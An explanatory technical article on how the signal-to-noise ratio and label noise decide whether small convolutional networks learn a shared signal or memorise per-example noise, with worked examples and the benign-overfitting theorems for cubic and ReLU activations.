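# Signal learning versus noise memorisation: how the signal-to-noise ratio and label noise decide what a neural network learns first

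## What are signal learning and noise memorisation?

Signal learning and noise memorisation are two ways a neural network can fit its training data. Suppose a network is trained to tell cats from dogs on 1,000 photographs, half of each animal, and 100 of the photographs have the wrong label. In signal learning, the network picks up features that cats share and dogs lack, such as the shape of the ears and muzzle. Its predictions then match the 900 correct labels, disagree with the 100 wrong ones, and are just as accurate on new photographs. In noise memorisation, the network picks up details specific to a single photograph, such as a radiator in the corner or the exact pattern of grain in the shadows, and associates them with that photograph's label. This can reproduce all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones, but it doesn't help the network classify new photographs, which lack those details.

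Networks usually do some of both. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the network's weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. Each step moves the weights partly towards the common feature and partly towards the particulars of individual examples. How fast each movement happens depends mainly on how strong the common feature is, how many examples there are and how many labels are wrong.

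The question came out of an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An image network called Inception still fitted every random label, though its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance. The same network reached 85.75% with the true labels, so it must be able to represent more than simple rules, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, then found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. Later work mostly agrees. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), networks still gave most mislabelled examples their true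 class after five passes through the data. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a counter-example from arithmetic tasks.

### Input noise and label noise

Papers on this subject use the word "noise" for two unrelated things. Input noise is the part of an input that differs from example to example and has nothing to do with the class. In the photographs, it is the radiator and the grain. Label noise is a wrong label. All 1,000 photographs have input noise, but only 100 have label noise. A network can memorise input noise even when every label is correct.

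The usual vocabulary makes this worse. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls examples with a wrong label "noisy samples", even though every example in the paper has a noise patch, and has to explain the term in a footnote. "Clean" and "mislabelled" are clearer names for examples with right and wrong labels. The label noise rate, p, is the share of training examples whose given label is wrong, so p = 0.1 in the cats and dogs example.

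Experiments can vary input noise and label noise separately, and networks respond to them differently. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random initialisations, and counted how often it misclassified each example. When the inputs were random static, all examples were about equally hard, with differences no larger than chance would produce. When the inputs were real images with random labels, some examples were consistently easier than others, which suggests that the network was still using patterns the images shared.

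A more recent comparison by Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, gave similar results. They trained a small image network to 100% training accuracy on two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One had 500 extra images of Gaussian static with random labels, and the other had wrong labels on 10% of the real photographs. They then measured which images contributed most to the directions in weight space to which the network's output is more or less sensitive. In the first layer, real photographs dominated the most sensitive directions, while the static images contributed mainly to the least sensitive ones. Mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across the whole range. One plausible explanation is that a cat labelled "dog" still has ears and a muzzle, so the early layers process it like any other cat,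 whereas static has no such features.

### The two-patch data model

Real photographs are too complicated for proofs about training, so much of the theory uses artificial data, in the version set out in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). An input consists of two patches, each a list of d numbers, and is generated as follows.

1. A fair coin decides the true label y, which is +1 ("cat") or −1 ("dog").
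2. One patch is yμ, where μ is a fixed vector, the same for the whole data set. This is the signal.
3. The other patch is ξ, a vector of d Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, fresh for every example and independent of the label. This is the input noise.
4. Chance decides which of the two positions holds the signal.

Every cat therefore has the same signal patch, μ, and every dog has −μ. Cats differ from one another only in ξ. The patches represent regions of an image, only some of which are relevant to the class.

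Cao and colleagues work without label noise, and for convenience they remove the component of ξ along μ, so that the two are exactly perpendicular. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, keep that component and add wrong labels. Each training example then has a given label ỹ, which equals the true label y with probability 1 − p and −y with probability p, where p is below one half. A flip changes only the label, so a mislabelled cat still has the signal patch +μ and an ordinary noise patch ξ, but its given label is −1.

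A correctly labelled cat image and a mislabelled one have identical signal patches, so any rule that uses only the signal gives both the same answer and gets one of the two labels wrong. Only the noise ξ can separate them. If the training set contains mislabelled examples, a network in this model therefore cannot interpolate, meaning fit every training label including the wrong ones, without memorising noise. A network may also memorise ξ when it has no need to.

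The two-patch model is crude. Real images of cats don't share one fixed vector, and a real photograph doesn't separate the ears and the background into different patches. The theorems hold exactly for two-patch data, but only experiments can show how much of them carries over to real images.

### Long, nearly perpendicular noise vectors

The theory assumes that d is much larger than n, the number of training examples. Random vectors with so many entries have two properties that make memorisation easy.

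First, the length ‖ξ‖ of a noise vector is close to σ√d. Its squared length is a sum of d squared random numbers, each of which averages σ², so the sum is close to σ²d. With d = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, the length is 1,000, give or take about 0.7.

Independent noise vectors are also almost perpendicular. The inner product of two of them, written ⟨ξ₁, ξ₂⟩, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum typically has size σ²√d. In the example that is 1,000, against a squared length of 1,000,000, so the cosine of the angle between the vectors is about 0.001. Cao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no inner product among all the pairs exceeds 2σ²√(d·log(4n²/δ)). For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the bound is about 8,900, so with probability at least 99%, all of the roughly half million pairs have inner products below 1% of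 the typical squared length.

It follows that a single vector of weights can store a separate label for every example. Consider

w = Σᵢ ỹᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

where i runs over the n training examples. Its inner product with the noise of example k is ỹₖ, from the term i = k, plus n − 1 small random contributions from the other terms. Those contributions add up to something of the order of √(n/d), which is about 0.03 for n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000. The result is close to +1 or −1 according to the label of example k, and it makes no difference whether that label is right. If n were close to d, the interference would be as large as the stored value and the scheme would fail. Hence the demand for a large d, which in the proofs is heavier than this rough estimate suggests: Kou and colleagues need d to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor.

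### The signal-to-noise ratio

Since ‖ξ‖ is nearly constant, a single number can express how strong the signal is relative to the input noise:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the signal patch divided by the typical length of the noise patch. For d = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 50, it is 50/1,000 = 0.05.

Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart along the direction of μ, even at a ratio of one twentieth. The noise there has a standard deviation of only σ = 1, against 50 for the signal, so a classifier that already knew μ would practically never make a mistake. The difficulty is finding μ, which is one direction among a million. During training, gradient descent can also reduce the error by fitting the noise vectors, each of which is twenty times as long as μ. More examples help because they all contain the same μ but each contains a different ξ, so the known thresholds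 between the two outcomes combine n with a power of the SNR. Cao and colleagues introduced their thresholds for a small network, but the ratio is also used for other networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) states its condition for the good outcome in terms of n · SNR².

### The network and its training

The network in these proofs is about the smallest that still learns features from data. It has 2m filters, each a vector of d weights. Half of them belong to class +1 and half to class −1. A filter w takes its inner product with each of the two patches and passes both results through an activation function φ, which turns negative values into zero. For the m filters of class +1 the network averages these responses:

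F₊(x) = (1/m) · Σᵣ [ φ(⟨wᵣ, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨wᵣ, ξ⟩) ]

F₋(x) is the same expression with the filters of class −1, and the output is f(x) = F₊(x) − F₋(x). A positive output means "cat". The formula contains y, but the network is not given y. It applies every filter to both patches and adds the results, so the sum is the same whichever patch holds the signal. Training changes only the filters, and the output weights stay at +1/m and −1/m. Kou and colleagues use the ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(0, z), and Cao and colleagues raise it to a power q greater than 2, which changes the thresholds.

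The quantity that training pushes up is the margin of each example, the output multiplied by the given label, ỹ·f(x). It is positive when the example is fitted. The loss on one example, the logistic loss, is log(1 + exp(−margin)), and the size of its slope is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(margin))

The slope determines how strongly an example influences the weight updates. It is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.007 at margin 5, and 0.993 at margin −5. An example that the network already fits well therefore has almost no further influence, and one that it gets badly wrong has nearly the maximum.

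One step of gradient descent on a filter w of class j (+1 or −1) is then

w ← w + (η/nm) · Σᵢ sᵢ · j·ỹᵢ · [ φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩) · yᵢμ + φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) · ξᵢ ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and φ′ is the slope of the activation, which is zero when the filter does not respond to the patch. Example i moves the filter towards its own two patches if its given label matches the filter's class, and away from them if it does not. The product ỹᵢyᵢ is +1 for a clean example and −1 for a mislabelled one, so clean and mislabelled examples push the filter in opposite directions along μ.

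Training starts from small random weights, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀. Because the weights are small, all outputs are nearly zero and every slope sᵢ starts at about one half. The early phase is the period in which the slopes keep a constant size, before any part of the weights has grown large, and most of the mathematics concerns it. The random start also gives each filter a slight overlap with the signal, of order σ₀‖μ‖, and with each noise vector, of order σ₀σ√d. In the running example with σ₀ = 0.00001, these are 0.0005 and 0.01. Their ratio is the SNR, so at a low SNR the filters initially overlap more with the input noise than with the signal. In a very wide network with large initial weights, the weights would hardly move from where they started. This regime is known as lazy training, and Han and colleagues point out that theories of it cannot describe how a network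 learns features.

### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

The update rule adds only multiples of μ and of the training examples' noise vectors to a filter. After any number of steps, then, the filter equals its starting value w₀ plus some amount of μ plus some amount of each ξᵢ:

w = w₀ + j·γ · μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. It is exact, and when d is larger than n the coefficients are unique, because the vectors are linearly independent with probability one. All coefficients start at zero. Signal learning is the growth of the signal coefficient γ, which measures how far the filter has moved along the signal. Noise memorisation is the growth of the noise coefficients ρᵢ, where ρᵢ measures how far the filter has moved along the input noise of example i. In the running example a filter has a million weights, but 1,001 coefficients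 fully describe how training has changed it.

Because of the division by the squared lengths, the coefficients measure how much the filter's inner products have grown since the start of training. Its inner product with jμ has grown by γ, exactly if the noise is perpendicular to the signal, and its inner product with ξᵢ has grown by approximately ρᵢ, with a small error from interference between noise vectors. The same decomposition is used to study very different training methods. For example, *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) applies it to noisy, privacy-preserving gradient descent.

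All n examples contribute to the same γ, but only example i contributes to ρᵢ. The coefficient ρᵢ is positive in filters of the class that example i is labelled as, and negative or zero in the others. The filters of class −1 therefore memorise the noise from the mislabelled cat as well as from the dogs.

To see why a large γ generalises, suppose that γ = 3 in every filter and all the ρᵢ are negligible. A new cat image has the signal patch μ and a noise patch that was not in the training data. Filters of class +1 have an inner product of about 3 with μ, and filters of class −1 have one of about −3, which ReLU turns into zero. The output is therefore close to +3, as it would be for any other cat.

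Now suppose instead that γ is negligible and that ρᵢ = 3 in every filter of the class given by example i's label. The network then fits every training example with a margin near 3, including those with wrong labels. For the new cat, the signal patch produces almost no output. The new noise patch is almost perpendicular to everything the filters have stored, so its inner product with a filter is a random number, typically below 0.1 in magnitude, whose sign is unrelated to whether the image shows a cat. The prediction is therefore no better than chance. A small training loss alone is not enough to tell whether the network has learned the signal or memorised the noise.

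A network can have both coefficients large, and a large ρᵢ need not harm its predictions on new examples. If γ = 1 and the random response to a new noise patch is around 0.1, the signal determines the prediction. But a mislabelled training example contains the noise ξᵢ that the network memorised, so once ρᵢ exceeds γ, the noise outweighs the signal and the network predicts the example's wrong label. The same network can therefore reproduce every mistake in its training set and still classify new animals correctly.

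### Benign and harmful overfitting

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Statistics textbooks had long treated such a fit as a recipe for bad predictions. The paper studies models with more parameters than examples, and takes the exact fit with the smallest weights. This fit's predictions are close to the best achievable if and only if the data have far more low-variance directions than examples, and those directions matter little for prediction. The model can fit the label noise along these directions with little effect on its predictions. In the two-patch model, the directions of the ξᵢ play a similar role.

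Overfitting is benign when a network interpolates and its test error is still near the best possible, and harmful when it interpolates and its test error is worse by a constant amount. The best possible error depends on the labels. In Kou and colleagues' set-up, training and test labels are both wrong at rate p, so even a perfect classifier has a test error of p. If a network gets the true class of a new example wrong with probability e, its test error is p + (1 − 2p)·e. Their theorem contrasts a test error barely above p with one of at least p + 0.1. For p = 0.1, the harmful case means that the network gets the true class wrong for at least one new example in eight. Cao and colleagues have no wrong labels, so their best possible error is zero, and they state the contrast in terms of the test loss, which is either arbitrarily small or at least a positive constant.

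*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) formally defines benign and harmful overfitting for a sequence of learning problems, rather than for a single trained network. The number of examples grows along the sequence, and the dimension, signal and noise may change with it. A sequence is "non-benign" if it fails the benign definition, but "harmful" only if its excess error stays above a constant. Experimenters use the words more loosely, calling overfitting benign when a network's test error is close to the lowest achievable and harmful when it is clearly higher.

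A small simulation by Kou and colleagues illustrates the benign case. They generated 20 two-patch examples with p = 0.1, σ = 1, d = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 5, which makes the SNR 0.5, and trained a ReLU network with m = 10 for 100 steps. The training loss went to zero, which requires fitting any wrong labels in the set. The test error fell to 0.1, the lowest any classifier could reach on those data.

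## When every label is correct, what signal-to-noise ratio separates learning from memorising?

In the two-patch model with correct labels, the threshold is near n·SNR^q = 1, where n is the number of training examples and q is the power in the activation function. Cao and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the signal when n·SNR^q is well above 1 and memorises the input noise when it is well below 1. The threshold comes from comparing how long the signal coefficient γ and the noise coefficients ρᵢ take to grow.

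The activation is φ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2. For positive z, its slope is q·z^(q−1), which is close to zero when z is small and increases with z, so a filter that barely responds to a patch learns very little from it. Other activations change the threshold, and ReLU, with q = 1, needs a separate analysis.

### How one training step changes γ and ρ

Writing the filter as a sum of signal and noise parts turns the gradient step into one update for each coefficient. For a filter w of class j, with every label correct, the updates are

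γ ← γ + (η/nm) · Σᵢ sᵢ · φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩) · ‖μ‖²

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + (η/nm) · sᵢ · φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) · ‖ξᵢ‖²  (if example i belongs to class j)

If example i belongs to the other class, the update of ρᵢ has a minus sign.

The learning rate η is divided by n because the loss is an average over examples, and by m because the output is an average over filters. Each push contains the slope sᵢ and the factor φ′, which measures how strongly the filter already responds to the patch. The squared length appears because adding c·μ to a filter raises its inner product with μ by c·‖μ‖², so the same push increases the response more for a longer patch.

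When every label is correct, no term in the sum for γ is negative, so γ never decreases. ρᵢ also never decreases in the filters of example i's own class.

The signal update sums over all examples i, which lets a short signal compete with long noise. A class +1 filter that starts with a small positive overlap with μ responds to the signal patch of every cat, and not at all to the −μ of the dogs. About n/2 equal terms add up and cancel the division by n, so the speed of signal learning doesn't depend on the number of examples. The update for ρᵢ has only one term and keeps its division by n, so more data helps in this model by slowing down memorisation.

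Some class +1 filters start with a negative overlap with μ, so they respond to the dogs instead. The dogs push them towards +μ too, but the push fades as the overlap approaches zero, and these filters stall. The results below therefore concern only the best filter of each class.

### How long each coefficient takes to grow

In the early phase every slope sᵢ is about one half. Call the filter's inner product with the signal a, and its inner product with the noise of example i, b. Ignoring the small interference between noise vectors, the updates become

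a ← a + A·a^(q−1), with A = ηq‖μ‖²/(4m)

b ← b + B·b^(q−1), with B = ηqσ²d/(2nm)

Neither equation contains the other's variable. As long as the slopes stay constant, the signal and the noise grow independently.

Growth of this kind accelerates sharply. When q = 3, each step adds an amount proportional to a². Once a has doubled, each step is four times as large but a has only twice as far to go to double again, so the next doubling takes half the time. Because the times keep halving, the first doubling takes about half of the total wait. A coefficient therefore stays near its starting size for most of the early phase and then grows rapidly, and its starting size largely determines when that happens. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) handles the general case similarly, by splitting the growth into stretches over which the quantity rises by a fixed factor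 and bounding the number of steps in each.

For small steps the update behaves like the differential equation da/dt = A·a^(q−1). Its solution reaches constant size after about

T = 1 / ((q−2) · A · a₀^(q−2))

steps, where a₀ is the starting value. The random initial weights give a₀ ≈ σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal and b₀ ≈ σ₀σ√d for the noise. Inserting these gives

T_signal ≈ 4m / (q(q−2) · η · σ₀^(q−2) · ‖μ‖^q)

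T_noise ≈ 2nm / (q(q−2) · η · σ₀^(q−2) · (σ√d)^q)

and therefore

T_noise / T_signal ≈ ½ · n · SNR^q

The learning rate, the number of filters and the scale of the initial weights all cancel. Two of the q powers of the SNR come from the squared lengths in the updates, and the other q − 2 come from the larger initial inner product that a longer patch tends to have with the random weights. The factor ½ appears because only half of the examples are cats. Cao and colleagues track the scaling but not constants like this one, so the threshold is usually written as n·SNR^q = 1, or SNR = n^(−1/q).

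For q = 3, the threshold SNR is 0.46 with 10 examples, 0.215 with 100 and 0.1 with 1,000. Halving the SNR requires eight times as many examples. At an SNR of 0.05, the value used for the cats and dogs earlier, 1,000 examples give n·SNR³ = 0.125, which is on the memorisation side of the threshold. By this estimate, reaching the threshold takes about 8,000 examples at q = 3 and 160,000 at q = 4.

### A worked example with 100 training images

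With q = 3 and n = 100, the threshold SNR is 100^(−1/3) ≈ 0.215, or about 0.27 if the factor ½ is kept. As before, d = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.00001. We also set m = 10 and η = 0.000001. The formulas above give these results for one SNR well below the threshold and one above it.

| | SNR = 0.05 | SNR = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the signal, ‖μ‖ | 50 | 500 |
| n·SNR³ | 0.0125 | 12.5 |
| Starting overlap with the signal | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
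| Starting overlap with each noise patch | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps until the signal overlap takes off | about 10.7 million | about 10,700 |
| Steps until the noise overlap takes off | about 67,000 | about 67,000 |

At an SNR of 0.5, the filters initially overlap twice as much with a noise patch as with the signal. The signal overlap still takes off in less than a sixth of the time the noise overlap needs, because 50 cat images all contribute to its growth. By then, according to the equation for b, the noise overlap has risen only from 0.0100 to about 0.0119.

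At an SNR of 0.05, the noise overlap starts growing rapidly 160 times sooner. By then the signal overlap has risen only from 0.000500 to about 0.000503, so γ is around 0.000003. The network now fits all 100 training images but has learned almost nothing about cats. For a new cat, the filters' response to the signal patch is roughly 0.0005³, about one ten-billionth. Their response to the new noise patch is about 0.01³, which is thousands of times larger and has a random sign. The output is close to zero, so the network guesses no better than chance, with a test loss near log 2 ≈ 0.69.

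### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues make this comparison rigorous, with one theorem for each side of the threshold. In the table, "large" means larger than a factor that grows only logarithmically with the quantities in the problem. Both theorems hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d over the random data and initial weights.

| | Signal learning | Noise memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | n·SNR^q large | 1/(n·SNR^q) large |
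| Signal coefficient γ | constant size in at least one filter of each class | no larger than about σ₀‖μ‖ in any filter |
| Noise coefficients ρᵢ | no larger than about σ₀σ√d in any filter | constant size for every example, in at least one filter of its class |
| Training loss | reaches any chosen ε | reaches any chosen ε |
| Test loss | at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | at least 0.1 |

The test loss stays above 0.1 throughout the training period that the memorisation theorem covers, so stopping earlier would not help. In this regime, the network never learns the signal before it memorises the noise.

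The proof of the bound for high signal-to-noise ratios relies on all cats sharing the same signal patch. When γ is large and the noise coefficients are tiny, every filter's inner product with a noise patch, old or new, is below ½ with overwhelming probability. The margin on a new image then differs by at most 1 from the margin on a well-fitted training image, which can raise the loss by only a constant factor and gives the 6ε term. The exp(−n²) term accounts for rare new images whose noise has a large inner product with a filter.

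Cao and colleagues contrast this with standard generalisation bounds, which usually limit the gap between training and test loss to order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If n is only a power of log d, those factors make such a bound useless, whereas their own bound is smaller than one over a power of d.

On the memorising side of the threshold, they show that for at least half of new images, neither class's filters produce a response above 1. The margin on those images is at most 1, so the loss on each is at least log(1 + 1/e) ≈ 0.31. The average test loss is therefore at least about 0.16, which they round down to 0.1. The bound is cautious, and the worked example suggests a test loss much closer to 0.69.

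### Why the early lead persists

The growth times above assume constant slopes, which no longer holds once the leading coefficient reaches constant size. From then on, each slope sᵢ depends on the network's output, and therefore on every filter and coefficient. The trailing coefficient could in principle still catch up, because it keeps growing at an accelerating rate. The proof therefore has two stages.

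The first stage covers early training and replaces the slopes with constant upper and lower bounds. In the signal case, Cao and colleagues calculate the latest time at which γ can reach 2 and the earliest time at which any noise coefficient can exceed σ₀σ√d/2, half the typical starting overlap. The condition on n·SNR^q makes the first time at most half the second.

In the signal case, the second stage shows that too little training is left for noise memorisation to catch up with signal learning.

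1. Pick a set of target weights W*, equal to the initial weights plus a fixed multiple of the signal in every filter. These weights fit all the examples. At the end of the early phase, the distance from the actual weights to W* is at most of order m^(3/2)/‖μ‖.
2. Each further step of gradient descent reduces the squared distance to W* by at least (2q − 1)·η times the current training loss, minus a small correction ηε. This uses the convexity of the logistic loss, and the fact that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^q.
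3. A squared distance cannot fall below zero. The training losses of all remaining steps, added together, are therefore at most of order m³/(η‖μ‖²).
4. The slope of an example is never larger than its loss, so the remaining slopes have a bounded sum too. These slopes multiply every push on the noise coefficients.

Let β = σ₀σ√d/2 be the largest size that any noise coefficient can have when the second stage begins. Adding up the remaining pushes shows that it can grow by at most about m²·SNR^(−2)·β^(q−1). Since n·SNR^q is at least 1, SNR^(−2) is at most n^(2/q), and the growth is at most

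(m² · n^(2/q) · β^(q−2)) · β

If the initial weights are small enough, the factor in brackets is below 1. Each noise coefficient then at most doubles and remains far below 1, while γ stays at 2 or more because it cannot decrease.

The argument for memorisation is the same with the roles of signal and noise exchanged. The target weights contain multiples of the training examples' noise vectors, and the signal coefficient at most doubles from its initial size of about σ₀‖μ‖. The condition q > 2 matters because it makes β^(q−2) small when the initial weights are small. A coefficient that has stayed near its initial size therefore receives updates too small to increase it much before the training loss becomes small. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) similarly describes the low-SNR case as one where the network fails to find useful features before the training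 loss becomes small.

The guarantee holds for a long but finite training time that grows in proportion to 1/ε. The logistic loss never reaches exactly zero, so the slopes never vanish, and the theorems do not cover unlimited training.

### Conditions on the dimension and the initial weights

The theorems need a very large d. Up to logarithmic factors, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴ for q = 3 and m²n⁴ for q = 4. The requirement becomes much stricter as q approaches 2, reaching m⁸n⁶ at q = 2.5.

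The reason lies mostly in the initial weights, which must be neither too large nor too small. Let L be the length of the longer of the two patches, so that σ₀L is the typical initial overlap with that patch. For q = 3 the proof requires, again up to logarithmic factors,

n/√d ≤ σ₀L ≤ 1/(m²n)

The upper limit on σ₀ keeps the trailing coefficient from growing in the second stage. Once the network has memorised some examples, their noise vectors can disturb its response to the others by up to about n/√d, and the lower limit keeps this interference from overwhelming the initial overlap from which the remaining examples start. Both limits can hold only if √d ≥ m²n², or equivalently d ≥ m⁴n⁴. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* uses the two limits for the same purposes in its analysis of plain gradient descent, where the lower one helps to ensure that memorisation dominates and the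 upper one keeps signal learning near its initial size even after the training loss has converged.

The worked example illustrates the mechanism, but the theorems do not cover it because it is far from meeting these conditions. With m = 10 and n = 100, m⁴n⁴ is 10¹², while d is 10⁶.

### The gap between the two conditions

Neither theorem applies in a band of SNR values between the two conditions. Cao and colleagues draw this band as a thin grey strip, which fairly describes how the conditions scale, since they differ only by logarithmic factors, but the band is wide at moderate sizes. Their appendix gives the conditions with most of the constants written out. For q = 3, m = 10, n = 100, the initial weights of the worked example and a failure probability of 1%, the signal-learning proof requires n·SNR³ to exceed a million, and the memorisation proof requires it to be below about 1/7,000. The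 unproved band at n = 100 therefore runs from an SNR of about 0.01 to above 20, and the estimated threshold of 0.215 lies inside it.

Much of this width probably comes from the proof and not from the network. In the signal case, for example, the proof bounds the growth of γ from below by an ordinary exponential, which is much slower than the real growth and adds a logarithm to the estimated time. But some of the width is real, because the noise overlaps differ from example to example at initialisation, so memorisation speeds up earlier for some examples than for others. Near the threshold, the network would probably memorise a few examples while it learns the signal, an outcome that neither theorem describes.

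### Simulations

In the conference version of the paper, Cao and colleagues trained the network with q = 3 and m = 10 on synthetic two-patch data with d = 400 and σ = 1, using 50 full passes at a learning rate of 0.01. They varied n from 1 to 100 and the SNR from 0 to 1, and every combination reached a training loss below 0.05. The test loss, measured on 100 new examples, was high when n and the SNR were small and low when both were large, with a clear transition between them. The estimated threshold n^(−1/3) falls from 1 to 0.215 over this range of n, so the experiments cover SNRs on both sides of it.

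This is decent evidence that the transition exists well outside the range of the proofs. With m = 10, the condition on d requires at least 10,000 even for a single training example, and the experiment used d = 400. It is weaker evidence for the exact form n·SNR^q. The paper shows the results as a colour map without error bars and doesn't fit a curve to the boundary, so a somewhat different exponent might have looked much the same.

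A second experiment used MNIST, which consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A real digit has no separate signal patch, so Cao and colleagues multiplied every pixel by a factor between 0.01 and 0.2, which they call the scaled SNR, and then added Gaussian noise to a border five pixels wide. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on 3,000 to 7,500 of these images for 2,000 epochs. All runs again reached a training loss below 0.05. The test loss, measured on 10,000 images altered in the same way, similarly went from high to low as the number of training images and the scaled SNR increased.

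This network breaks several of the theory's assumptions. It has more layers, uses ReLU, and has overlapping patches, and the signal and the noise sometimes share a patch. The same qualitative pattern still appeared, which suggests that the competition between a shared feature and individual noise doesn't depend on the details of the two-patch model. The experiment cannot test the numerical threshold, because the scaled SNR is not the ratio in the theorems and the exponent q has no counterpart in this ReLU network.

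## Why does the threshold change with the activation function and with the measure of success?

The activation function determines whether an early lead in signal learning or noise memorisation grows. In the cubic network, the more strongly a filter already responds to a patch, the faster it learns from that patch, so once the signal or noise coefficient grows large, the other stays near its starting size. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every patch that a filter responds to, however weakly, so signal learning and noise memorisation advance together in a fixed proportion. Kou and colleagues proved that a ReLU network generalises once n·d·SNR⁴ exceeds a constant, whereas the cubic network needs n·SNR³ to be large.

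Which process dominates then depends on the measure of success, because the stored noise can outweigh the signal on a training example and still hardly affect the response to a new one.

### Steady growth with ReLU

Early in training every slope sᵢ is about one half. For a ReLU filter of class j, with correct labels, the updates reduce to

γ ← γ + (η/nm) · (n/2) · ½ · ‖μ‖²

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + (η/nm) · ½ · σ²d  (if example i has label j and the filter responds to ξᵢ)

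Neither increment depends on the size of the existing response, so both coefficients grow in a straight line.

The first update contains the factor n/2 because half of the examples push any given filter along the signal. Among the class +1 filters, the cats push those that overlap positively with μ, and the dogs push those that overlap negatively. The filters with negative overlap stall in the cubic network. With ReLU, the dogs push them at full strength until their overlap turns positive, and then the cats push them instead, so every filter learns the signal, not only the best one in each class. Wrong labels multiply the signal push by about 1 − 2p, as long as all examples push equally hard.

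The noise coefficients grow in fewer places. At the start, a filter responds to about half of all noise patches, and it stores only those whose examples carry its own label. That makes about n/4 examples. Kou and colleagues show that this set never loses a member during training: each push from example i strengthens the filter's response to ξᵢ, and interference from other examples is too weak to switch the response off. Dividing the growth of γ by the combined growth of the positive noise coefficients gives

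γ / Σᵢ ρᵢ ≈ (n/2)·‖μ‖² / ((n/4)·σ²d) = 2·SNR²

The theorem has no explicit constant in place of the 2, but it shows that the ratio stays of order SNR² at every step of a very long training run. The slopes sᵢ multiply both updates, so when the network fits its examples better and the slopes fall, signal learning and noise memorisation slow down by the same factor. This requires the slopes of different examples to stay within a constant factor of one another, which Kou and colleagues prove separately. The noise coefficients reach constant size after on the order of nm/(ησ²d) steps and then grow only logarithmically.

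### The same weights on training examples and on new ones

A single training example contributes to its own ρᵢ but shares γ with everyone else. Dividing the two updates gives

γ / ρᵢ ≈ n·SNR²/2

About half of the filters in a class store any given example's noise, so the signal contributes γ to the network's output and the noise contributes roughly ρᵢ/2. The ratio of the two is n·SNR². When it is well below 1, the network's output on a training example depends mostly on that example's stored noise. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* fixes n·SNR² at constant order so that neither contribution is negligible.

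A new example has a noise patch ξ that the network has never met. A filter's response to it is the sum of ρᵢ·⟨ξᵢ, ξ⟩/‖ξᵢ‖² over the examples it has stored. Each term has a random sign and a typical size of ρ/√d, because independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. About n/4 such terms add up to roughly

ρ · √(n/4) / √d = (ρ/2) · √(n/d)

The response to the signal is γ ≈ ρ·n·SNR²/2. The signal response is therefore larger than the random one by a factor of

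√(n·d) · SNR²

Squaring this factor gives n·d·SNR⁴, which equals n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). Averaging over the filters of a class reduces the random response by only a constant factor, because different filters store many of the same examples.

At a fixed SNR, a larger d increases n·d·SNR⁴ and helps, because the noise in new data overlaps less with the noise in the training data. But if ‖μ‖ and σ stay fixed while d grows, the SNR falls. Since n·d·SNR⁴ equals n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), it shrinks as d grows, and the net effect is harmful.

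The random initial weights also respond to new noise, and this response typically has size σ₀σ√d. Kou and colleagues require σ₀ to be at most of order √n/(σd), which keeps this response no larger than the one from stored noise.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

Kou and colleagues allow a small share p of wrong labels, and prove three things that hold together with high probability.

1. The training loss falls to any chosen ε, after a number of steps of order nm/(ηεσ²d), up to logarithms.
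2. If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)).
3. If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The paper does not specify the constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. The statements about test error also hold for any later stopping time, up to a limit that is polynomial in the size of the problem. The exponential in the second statement has the form expected from the estimate above, because a Gaussian variable exceeds z standard deviations with probability about exp(−z²/2), and here z² is n·d·SNR⁴ up to a constant.

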